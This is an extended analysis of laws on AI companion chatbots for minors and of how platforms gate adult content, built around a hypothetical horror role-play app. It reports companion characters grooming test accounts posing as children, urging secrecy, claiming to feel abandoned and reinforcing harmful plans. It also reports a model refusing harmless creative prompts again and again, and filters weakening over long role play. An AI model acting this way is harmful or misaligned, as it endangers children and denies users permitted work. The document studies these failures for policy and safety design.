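The December 2025 draft would have allowed emotional companions for all minors with a guardian's explicit consent. The final text is stricter about partners and relatives but more lenient about other characters, which users aged 14 to 17 can talk to without a guardian's consent.

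Article 6 of China's Measures encourages providers to expand into children's care, so a patient tutor or a fellow adventurer may well be lawful. A best friend is harder to classify, because the Measures don't define "intimate relationship". Family roles in fiction are also unclear. If a story casts the user as a princess and the character as her father, he is a relative within the plot. A regulator worried about dependence would presumably care more about whether he acts as a father to the user outside the story, but Article 14 doesn't make that distinction. The safe choice is to give the character a role outside the family, such as captain of the princess's guard.

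Providers must also build a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of real life. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The protections must suit different age groups. Article 14 doesn't set a number of hours for the time limits or define the overview, which could mean total hours or a summary of what the child discussed. A summary could reveal to parents something a 16-year-old has told a character but not them.

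Qwen and Doubao withdrew their characters in July. Qwen closed its service immediately, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their data, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Other chatbot apps reported an influx of users from the two services and began requiring identity checks.

Adults lost these characters too, so the closures went well beyond what Article 14 requires. Unfinished safety assessments may have been a bigger reason for the closures than the article. There appear to be no figures on how many minors stopped using companions and how many moved to another app, perhaps with a parent's identity card.

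### Safeguards in the American states

Most state companion laws let minors use companion chatbots if the provider takes reasonable measures against certain behaviour. Besides sexual content, Tobey and colleagues identify emotional manipulation as a common target, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Washington's law also lists imitating a romantic partnership, which brings it close to China's ban on virtual partners.

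The other target is engagement techniques, such as points or rewards for using the chatbot more. If Hollowmere awarded a badge for talking to the vampire seven nights in a row, it would have to turn the badge off for minors. Giving users a silver dagger for solving a riddle is probably acceptable, since it rewards play within the story, but giving it only after another hour of chatting is much closer to awarding the badge.

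Providers generally also have to give parents tools for managing privacy settings and screen time. These tools work only if a parent knows about the account and uses them.

A company's own safety testing can count against it under Connecticut's test, which is whether a chatbot is foreseeably "capable of" listed harms. Suppose Hollowmere tests its app with simulated teenagers and gets a harmful reply in one of every 200 long conversations. In most states, the company could use this result to argue that its safeguards are reasonable, but in Connecticut the same result suggests that it could foresee the harm.

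Refusing to test wouldn't help a company much, because the legal standard is what is reasonably foreseeable, and the weaknesses of language models are well known. Read literally, this standard could exclude every open-ended chatbot, since almost any model will eventually give a bad reply under enough pressure. A court might instead consider only what the chatbot does in realistic use. Until a court decides, some companies may block minors in Connecticut.

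The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he had a similar concern that such broad restrictions could unintentionally become a total ban for minors. Connecticut adopted its version of the foreseeability test the following year.

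### New York and California go further

New York's second companion law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from offering minors any of twelve "unsafe" features, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). Some are familiar, such as promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy. Others make ordinary role play very difficult:

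- The chatbot can't suggest that it is a character, even a fictional one, who is human, alive or feels human emotions.
- It can't imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or present personal opinions.
- It can't ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions.
- It can't use health information or personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago.

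The vampire fails the first of these because he is lonely and often furious, even though he is not human and arguably not alive. Nearly every other engaging character would fail it too. A third-person narrator might be acceptable, because the rule concerns what the chatbot suggests about itself, but no court has considered that argument.

The memory rule would stop a character from using what a child confided in earlier sessions to build a relationship. It would probably still let the character remember story events, such as the child's traveller losing a horse. But the rule makes no exception for safety. If a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday and again on Thursday, a crisis filter that connects the two messages would be using health information from an earlier session. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and should clarify whether such filters are allowed.

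New York's law also covers general assistants, except those that serve a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and can't discuss anything else. An assistant that praises a pupil's essay might therefore breach the rule on flattery. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says the law leaves unclear where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

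Operators must also withhold these features from any user until an approved age check shows they are an adult. An adult who refuses the check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, objected that this requirement undermines the bill's definition of a minor, which depends on what the operator actually knows. The final text has the same problem. The memo also warned that pupils from poorer families, who may use AI because they can't afford a tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew their products.

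California's new legislation leaves more of the ordinary product available to minors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft, *SB 1119* (2026), describes default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. The chatbot could keep past conversations only if a parent agreed. Parents could loosen these defaults or, for a child under 16, switch the chatbot off. The draft restricted flattery only when it was excessive and likely to impair the child's autonomy, so a detective character could congratulate a user on a clever deduction.

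Legislators amended the bill before Newsom signed it in September, so these details may have changed. CalMatters reports that the signed law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. Levy adds that companies must assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Most of California's requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

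### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

The best-known attempt to keep minors out was made by a company, Character.AI. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit.

Character.AI replaced open-ended chats for minors with Stories, a guided form of fiction in which the user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that shape the plot. Minors could still create videos with characters. Stories keeps much of the fiction but makes it harder to confide in a character every night, since the user chooses how the story continues instead of conversing freely.

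There is little evidence about what the change achieved. Press reports of teenagers upset at losing their characters show that some were attached to them, but not what they did next. In December 2025, journalists from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* easily reached the adult version by lying about their age. Their test revealed a weakness in the age checks, but it did not measure how many teenagers exploited it.

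In a Pew Research Center survey from September and October 2025, just before the announcement, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI. Repeating the question would show whether that share fell. A longer study would be needed to find out whether those who left spent more time with friends or moved to an app with weaker safeguards, and nobody appears to have published one.

### The bills in Congress

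The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would bar all companies from providing minors with AI companions that simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm or violence, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026.

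On 29 June, the US House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require new parental controls, including for chatbots, and "reasonable policies" against certain online harms.

Supporters of the rival Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate consider that standard too weak. Their bill would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal duty to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots that the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

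Two other Senate bills address chatbots directly. *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (News 12, 2026). Unlike the GUARD Act, the Kim-Husted bill would still allow children to use friendly characters.

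Neither the GUARD Act nor the KIDS Act would stop states from setting stricter rules. The amended GUARD Act expressly leaves state law in place. The KIDS Act would originally have overridden more state laws, but a June compromise negotiated by Democrat Frank Pallone allows stricter ones. Hollowmere would still have to follow New York's twelve prohibitions if either bill passed. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI. His December 2025 executive order called for a federal law overriding state AI rules, but made an exception for child safety.

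None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The EU: proposals but no specific ban

No EU law specifically bans AI companions for minors. The AI Act prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, but a friendly character does not violate that prohibition merely because the user is 13.

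In a resolution of 26 November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 across the EU for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It isn't binding, and only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation. Some members want AI companions classified as high-risk, but that wouldn't automatically ban them for minors.

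So far, the Commission has mostly favoured safeguards. Its 2025 guidelines on minors recommend that platforms neither turn on built-in chatbots by default for children nor encourage children to use them. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026. This consumer law would address manipulative and addictive design and could affect companions. No EU-wide age limit for companions appears to have become law by December 2026.

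EU member states can add their own rules. Italy's 2025 AI law requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI, similar to China's rule for characters that aren't partners or relatives. Hollowmere would need that consent in Italy even though the AI Act doesn't require it.

### Whether to keep minors out

Supporters of prohibition think the relationship itself can harm a child. Even if a filter blocks all explicit content, a lonely 13-year-old may still come to believe that only the chatbot understands her. Zhang Linghan, an AI law scholar, argued in comments reported by Sixth Tone that emotional dependence on such services can weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, defended her state's law on similar grounds, saying that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends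 or girlfriends (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

A ban also avoids relying on companies to act against their commercial interest. Flattery brings users back, so a company that removes it may lose them to one that doesn't. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots had told children that the chatbots were real and felt abandoned, or had instructed children to hide a relationship. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes these reports at length, and they show that serious failures occur but not how common they are.

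Common Sense Media is more flexible in practice than in its advice to parents. It has recommended that nobody under 18 use social AI companions, but it worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure that would have regulated chatbots for children without banning them, until the two halted the effort. Common Sense Media also helped develop New York's law, according to the New York State Senate.

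The main opponents of a ban include technology groups and free-speech advocates. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, from ITIF, the think tank that also published Ambrose's report, argues that minors use companions to practise social skills, get advice and have fun. It objects that the act gives parents no way to consent and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. Ambrose recommends transparency and parental controls instead. OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping young users, supported California's approach because it preserves access to AI tools.

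ITIF also says that most young people treat companions as tools and don't confuse them with friends. Even if that is true, research quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis suggests that users often respond emotionally to a chatbot they know isn't a person. The objection about maturity is stronger, because China's consent rule at 14 and California's proposed switch for under-16s show that a law can treat older teenagers differently.

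ITIF expects the GUARD Act to fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech based on content. *Brown*, the video game case, supports this view because it recognized that minors have a right to most fiction. Narrowing the ban to romantic partners would only partly solve the problem, since states can restrict sexual material for minors, but a love story without it is as protected as a violent story. Legislators could reply that they are regulating a product that simulates a relationship, and courts have yet to decide whether that makes a difference.

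The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. The best trials of attachment and loneliness studied adults, and no long-term randomised trial of companions with minors appears to exist. A ban therefore relies on precaution and individual cases. A ban is easier to justify for virtual partners, which exist mainly to create attachment, than for every character that shows emotion, and New York's wording covers both.

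### A version for Hollowmere's minors

Hollowmere's 15-year-old user would get quite different products in different jurisdictions. The vampire character is too violent to offer her in China, so this table uses two gentler characters: a boyfriend who never discusses sex, and a detective who remembers what she has told him about herself.

| Rule | Boyfriend | Detective | Parents' role |
|---|---|---|---|
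| China | Banned | Allowed in minor mode | Alerts, usage overview, character blocking, spending limits |
| EU | No specific ban | No specific ban | Depends on national law |
| New York, from January 2027 | Banned | Banned if he seems alive or uses her earlier personal remarks | No power to consent |
| California, June draft of SB 1119 | Not expressly banned | Allowed, but needs a parent's consent to remember her | Can change time and memory limits |
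| Connecticut, from 2027 | Banned if listed harms are foreseeable | Same test | Can't rescue a chatbot that fails the test |
| GUARD Act, if passed | Banned | Probably banned | No power to consent |

The company could build a separate story mode for minors, similar to Character.AI's Stories. A narrator would describe the detective in the third person, and the software would store the plot but not details of the user's private life. No character would act as the user's partner or relative, and the mode would not award badges for nightly use. Use would be limited to two hours a day by default, and parents could shorten that limit and block characters and spending.

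This design would fit China's rules well and give Hollowmere a reasonable argument in New York. Connecticut would remain a risk if users could type anything, so the version there should offer only prepared choices. A 15-year-old in Germany would lose characters that no EU rule forbids. Hollowmere could restore some of them there, but it would have to maintain and test another version of the app.

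## How platforms separate adult from general content

To run a separate story mode for minors, Hollowmere must be able to identify which characters and replies belong in it. A content gate does this, usually by combining several layers, from a label on the character to a filter on each reply. Every layer sometimes lets through material it should stop and sometimes blocks a harmless story, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

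### Rating the character

The simplest way to separate adult from general content is to rate it. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story, published scenarios carry ratings similar to film ratings. The game's guidebook compares its Teen level to PG-13. Characters can get hurt or die, but without gore or excessive detail, and they can flirt but not have explicit sex.

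These ratings sort the catalogue but don't control what the model writes. *Playing AI Dungeon*, a guide from the game's developer, Latitude, warns that a rating doesn't limit what can happen in an adventure. Players who want a limit have to use separate safety settings. Latitude also doesn't moderate private scenarios, except to block content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. A story that begins in a Teen-rated scenario can therefore end in a massacre. Ratings can also be too strict. A mature rating on Hollowmere's vampire would hide him from a 15-year-old even if she only wanted to play chess with him.

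App stores separate content even more crudely, with one rating for the whole app. Apple bases its rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. When xAI launched an animated companion called Ani in its Grok app in July 2025, Apple's store rated the app 12+, although Ani could appear in lingerie and talk about sex. Apple has since replaced its 12+ and 17+ levels with 13+, 16+ and 18+.

A company could have a language model rate each character card, but models are biased about what restricted material contains. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) compared models' responses about restricted books with the books' actual content. The responses mentioned sexual content 87.5% of the time, although only about 60–70% of the books contain any. Violence came up more often in responses about unrestricted books, many of them classics such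 as *War and Peace*. An automatic rater might therefore label a card as adult merely because it resembles a frequently banned novel.

### Reviewing what users write

A reviewer who reads the full character card can catch problems that its author didn't declare. Reviewers need judgement, as the range of topics in JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* suggests. The role-play platform has policies on step-families, shape-shifters, torture, cannibalism and characters who seem like minors, among other topics. Another platform, ISEKAI ZERO, shows writers examples of rejected characters and has a "smut" tag as well as an 18+ tag. Its guide also has a section for writers who object that similar stories were accepted, so some of them presumably find its decisions inconsistent.

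Review fails when nobody reads the character card, or when a harmless-looking card leads to harmful chats. In 2024, Futurism found characters on Character.AI that broke the company's rules, including some that invited users to discuss suicidal thoughts and others that took part in role play about child sexual abuse.

Software can help moderators decide which character cards to read first. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested characters on 16 platforms and trained a model to predict which ones would give unsafe answers. With an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, the model is reliable enough to prioritize cards for review, but not to reject them automatically.

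On 13 of the 16 platforms, popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Hollowmere should therefore review its most popular characters first, including its vampire character. This will be commercially awkward because those characters bring in the most users.

### Instructions and filters

The company can also add its own instructions to every prompt, for instance to end a scene before any sex. This costs little and needn't interrupt the story, because the model can steer the plot elsewhere. But the model may not follow the instructions, especially if the character card contradicts them.

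Filters check the text, so they can catch content that nobody could have predicted from the character card. They work best on obvious cases. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 language models judge 2,123 real conversations with Replika, and the models were good at finding explicit harm but weak on implicit harm. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, reports two common errors by the classifier, which flagged harmless text because it contained a trigger word and missed harmful requests inside elaborate fiction. Some of the test data was also questionable. One benchmark marked a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as unsafe.

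Horror fiction contains many words that can trigger content filters, and a vampire story can hardly avoid mentioning blood. Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNN in June 2025 that the app's filter too often blocked "perfectly harmless" things, such as mentions of blood (CNN, 2025).

Even a small error rate becomes noticeable in a long story. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a story with 200 harmless replies has an 87% chance of at least one needless interruption.

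What an app does after blocking a message also matters. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test, reported in a bankruptcy filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old on Character.AI. The filter stopped one message during a sexual exchange but let the conversation continue, and the character, supposedly aged 21, then tried to move the researcher to a private chat. If Hollowmere blocks a sexual reply to a suspected child, it should end the scene and lock that character for the account.

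A chat filter checks only the conversation, so an app's portraits, menus and notifications need their own checks. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found erotic content, manipulative design and game-like rewards.

### Separate models and adult modes

Character.AI gave teenagers a different model. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) noted that it is difficult to make a model safer when its purpose is to create fictional worlds. According to ConductAtlas' archive, the company's guidelines describe more conservative classifiers and a smaller set of characters for under-18s, and its terms of service add that filters remove characters related to sensitive or mature topics. The guidelines still described the teenage model in May 2026, six months after the company ended open-ended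 chat for minors, so it is unclear how much of this system remains in use.

Safety training can make models worse at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to pure villains, and found that the models' portrayals became less faithful at each step down. They struggled most with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. A heavily restricted model might have Hollowmere's vampire shout at the miller instead of charming his way into the house. The fiction would be worse, and the extra aggression wouldn't obviously make it safer.

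An adult mode can affect safety beyond sexual content. Wei and colleagues were able to compare adult and general characters on nine platforms. The adult characters gave more unsafe answers overall on all nine, and the difference was significant on five. The researchers suggest that tuning a model for sexual content may weaken its other protections. Another possible explanation is that people who write adult characters write nastier ones. Either way, a company that opens an adult mode should retest everything in it, including the crisis protocol.

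### How five companies draw the line

Character.AI's guidelines prohibit pornographic content and nudity for all users, including adults, as well as real-world violence and extremist ideologies, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*. Its separation of teenagers from adults was therefore mostly about mature themes and suggestive scenes.

Character.AI, which set these rules, is in bankruptcy and may soon have a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. The sale would transfer adults' accounts and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The buyer has promised to maintain the current safety standards, though it could later change any rule that the law doesn't require.

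OpenAI planned an adult mode but has not released it. According to TechSpot, chief executive Sam Altman promised erotica for verified adults in October 2025, and it was due in the first quarter of 2026. On 26 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely after criticism from staff and investors. OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced one by early December.

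OpenAI has released the restricted half of the system but delayed the adult half. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began rolling out on 19 August with filters for subjects including self-harm, violence and eating disorders. OpenAI automatically moves registered users to it if its software estimates that they are under 18. The delay to the adult half is understandable, because age estimates that are accurate enough for assigning users to a restricted version may still be too unreliable for unlocking sexually explicit content. Every minor whom the software mistook for an adult would get access.

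xAI took the opposite approach with Ani. As users chatted with her, an affection score rose and unlocked more revealing content. That gate measures devotion, so a lonely 14-year-old with plenty of free time would pass it easily. Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenage accounts between November 2025 and January 2026 and reported that it produced sexually violent language even in Kids Mode.

Tightening restrictions on adult content can distress users who are already attached to a companion, as happened with Replika. Its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play in February 2023, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The change affected the whole relationship, beyond the scenes that Luka wanted to block. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

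The Chinese company MiniMax separates users by region. It runs Xingye in mainland China and Talkie abroad, so it can follow China's rules on emergency contacts and historical nihilism without applying them to users elsewhere. It must therefore maintain two catalogues and test two sets of filters. Chinese criminal law can still apply to Chinese developers who run an app abroad. A court in Yuyao convicted developers who had launched their service on an overseas platform, so MiniMax has good reason to keep explicit content out of Talkie too. Nobody appears to have published a test that puts the same questions to both apps.

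A working filter also needs a sensible policy to enforce. In 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document with guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A filter that correctly enforced those guidelines would have let such conversations through. Meta told Fortune that the examples in the document were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

### What audits have measured

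The clearest figures for accounts registered to minors come from two American child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. In 2025, adult researchers used such accounts to talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups campaign on this issue and chose which characters to test, so the rate may not match an ordinary teenager's experience, but it is still far too high for a product that had a separate model for teenagers.

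Common Sense Media reached a similar verdict on OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that safeguards OpenAI had advertised did not work as promised. Brinsa describes a separate test of ChatGPT's parental alerts in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations, though four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail.

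*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users, each given a personality and a crisis. With simulated adolescents who had suicidal thoughts, companion apps produced an average of 10.6 warning signs of harm per trial, compared with 4.2 for general-purpose models. Across the study, companion apps fully recognised the crisis 49.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for general-purpose models. Harmful replies remained common even after an app had recognised the crisis, so better detection alone wouldn't solve the problem.

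*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examined 1,674 dialogues between simulated users and Replika and found that supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce a user's harmful behaviour. A filter for sex and gore would miss this kind of harm, because a reply that agrees with someone's plan to stop eating may contain neither.

The largest comparison is by Wei's team. On each platform, 100 popular and 100 randomly chosen characters answered 5,000 provocative questions from a standard safety test, each in a new chat. An automatic judge marked 65.1% of the answers as unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Joyland did worst, at about 80%. LoveScape did best, at just under 39%, but still worse than every general-purpose model. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate and Talkie the fifth-lowest.

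In one test, characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content did so in response to 46% of the questions designed to elicit it. The researchers didn't compare accounts of different ages, so the result shows how well character labels work but not whether age gates do. Some answers counted as "unsafe" may also suit a villain, and the researchers say they don't want to eliminate all of them.

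Much less evidence exists on filters that refuse harmless fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. In its tests, OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept refusing when the researchers tried again. These examples come from general tools and don't give a refusal rate for role-play apps.

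Users often can't tell why a character has become duller. When Character.AI users complained in June 2024 that their characters had changed, the company told 404 Media that it had made no major changes but that some users might have been in a test. No public audit appears to have measured both how often an app misses harmful content and how often it blocks harmless content, so nobody can say which company best balances protecting users with leaving their stories alone.

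### Why filters weaken over long role play

Conversations often become unsafe only after several turns. In seven-turn tests by Liao and colleagues, 44% of the conversations that became unsafe did so only after the third turn, and 16% only in the last two. Chats on Hollowmere can be much longer, and some people there have talked to the vampire character every night for months.

Longer conversations are more likely to include a harmful reply partly because they contain more replies. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful and getting past the filter, the chance of at least one such reply in 200 is 63%, even if the filter works equally well throughout.

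The model also tends to continue in the style of the text it receives, and as a story grows, the company's instructions make up a smaller share of that text. Each scene may be only slightly darker than the one before, so no single reply stands out, even when the story has reached content that would have been unacceptable at the start.

When a conversation no longer fits in the prompt, the app drops old messages or replaces them with a summary. If the summary leaves out that a character is 15, neither the model nor the filter can take it into account. A filter that checks only the latest message misses an age stated earlier even in a short conversation, but rereading the whole history for every reply would be slow and expensive.

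Hollowmere can reduce these problems by repeating its instructions near the end of the prompt and keeping characters' ages in a record that summaries can't alter. A fast filter could check each reply while a slower one reviews whole scenes every few minutes. The slower filter would sometimes find harmful content only after the user had read it, but it could still stop the next scene.

### A gate for Hollowmere

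The gate has to treat "unknown age" as a separate category. On Hollowmere, this category covers users who entered an adult birth date that nothing else supports. Minors would get permitted content through the narrated story mode. In China, users of unknown age would get the same mode as a precaution. They would also get it in New York from January 2027, because the state's new law requires platforms to withhold ordinary companion features until they check a user's age.

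| Content | User | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and death without gore | Any age | Open | Open | Open |
| Graphic horror | Adult | Open after a warning; not on the home page | Open after a warning | Open after a warning |
| Graphic horror | Minor | Blocked | Milder version | Milder version |
| Graphic horror | Unknown | Blocked | Milder version | Open after a warning; milder version in New York |
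| Romance with the user, without sex | Adult | Open | Open | Open |
| Romance with the user, without sex | Minor | Blocked | Mild romance for older teenagers, where national law allows | Blocked |
| Romance with the user, without sex | Unknown | Blocked | Open | Open, except in New York |
| Explicit sexual text about fictional adults | Adult | Blocked | Open after age verification | Open after an age check |
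| Explicit sexual text about fictional adults | Minor or unknown | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sexual content about minors, sexual images of real people without consent, encouragement of a user's suicide, usable instructions for killing | Any age | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Some of these choices are stricter than the law requires. American states can't ban violent fiction for minors, but Hollowmere can still give a 13-year-old a version with fewer wounds. The vampire would still kill the miller, but the narrator would move on before describing the body. This removes less of the story than blocking the character would.

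Hollowmere should probably leave out the explicit mode, at least at first. Apple prohibits overtly sexual material in apps, and Google Play prohibits AI apps made mainly for sexual gratification, so the mode might have to run on a separate website. Most users come for the horror anyway. Leaving out explicit scenes would also help the company avoid Georgia's age check.

A filter for minors needs more than a list of forbidden words. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) showed parents and experts real conversations between young people and AI characters. Their judgements depended on the young person's maturity, the character's age, whether the user or the AI was leading the conversation, and how often the two talked. A 16-year-old who writes a clumsy first kiss between two classmates is in a different situation from one whom an adult character keeps steering towards romance. Hollowmere's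 filter should record who introduced the subject and the character's age before filtering the content.

The company should have adult staff test the gate using accounts with ages marked as 15, 25 and unknown, in stories of at least 200 replies. It should count the harmful replies that got through and the harmless scenes that the filter blocked, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Even if 300 independent test stories produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If each of the 150,000 monthly users in China alone played one such story a month, that rate could mean 1,500 failures a month.

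## Filings, inspections and penalties

Regulators will want to see some of Hollowmere's test results. In China, these would go into a safety assessment, and California and Colorado require yearly reports from July 2027. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires no filing, but fines for breaching it can be far higher than those under China's Anthropomorphic AI Measures.

### China: assessments before launch and as the service grows

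Article 22 of the Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires providers to assess the safety of their own service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do this when they launch a companion service or add companion features to an existing product, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must also do it when there is a possible risk to national security or the public interest, or when regulators order an assessment.

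Hollowmere's Chinese version has 150,000 monthly users, so it needs an assessment even if it launched before the Measures took effect. Replacing its language model could require another assessment, because the choice of model strongly affects how often characters give harmful replies.

The assessment must cover safeguards, training data, how the service handles users in crisis, protections for minors and elderly people, complaints, and fixes for any major safety problems. It must also cover the number of users, how long they spend on the service and their ages. Hollowmere would struggle to report ages because it knows only the birth dates that users typed.

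Article 22 doesn't require the provider to wait for approval before launching. App stores provide some control over launches, because they must check an app's assessment and filings, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Provincial regulators review the reports on paper every year. If a provider hasn't done a proper assessment, the regulators can order a new one and inspect the provider's premises.

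The algorithm filing is a separate duty under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A provider covered by those rules must describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment within ten working days of starting its service. Latham & Watkins advises companies that have already filed to check whether their companion features require an update. The firm also points to ethics rules from March 2026 that require expert review of some high-risk AI work affecting people's emotions or health.

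### Who may see and reuse the chats

Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to protect chats with safeguards such as encryption and access controls, and to let users copy and delete their chat history. Hollowmere would also have to remove deleted chats from its memory system. Otherwise, the vampire character might mention a divorce discussed in chats the user had deleted.

Providers can't give chats to third parties unless the law allows it or the person concerned has clearly agreed. They also need separate consent before training a model on chats that contain sensitive personal information. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, sensitive information includes health information and all personal information about children under 14. Months of nightly conversation will almost certainly include something sensitive, and filtering software will miss some of it. Unless Hollowmere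 gets separate consent, the safer choice is not to train on users' chats.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows why the rule on third parties matters. In November, Constantin (2026) reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction (*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, according to Giella (*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company has since announced a sale that would exclude under-18 accounts but transfer adults' chat histories.

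Excluding the accounts doesn't remove what the company's models may already have learned from them. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have had no right to collect some of the data behind its models, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them. He also cites a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. Hollowmere should block such promises, because users may believe them even when they are part of a story.

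American bankruptcy law doesn't ban the sale of users' chats outright. If the sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court must first appoint a privacy ombudsman and hold a hearing. Chinese law is less clear. Article 16 requires consent, but the Personal Information Protection Law lets a bankrupt company transfer personal data if it tells people who will receive it, and such a transfer may count as one of Article 16's exceptions. In the EU, a buyer would need a legal ground under the GDPR, with stricter conditions for chats about health or sex life.

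### Why suspension matters more than the Chinese fines

Under Article 30 of the Measures, authorities first apply the penalties in other laws and regulations. If none applies, they can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and require it to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000) if the breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

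Even the highest of these fines would be minor for a company of Hollowmere's size. Losing its place in the app stores would be much worse. Authorities can also summon the company's legal representative to explain a safety risk, and a provider that discovers a major risk must itself restrict or suspend the service. Developers can also face prison under criminal law, and those behind Alien Chat received prison sentences.

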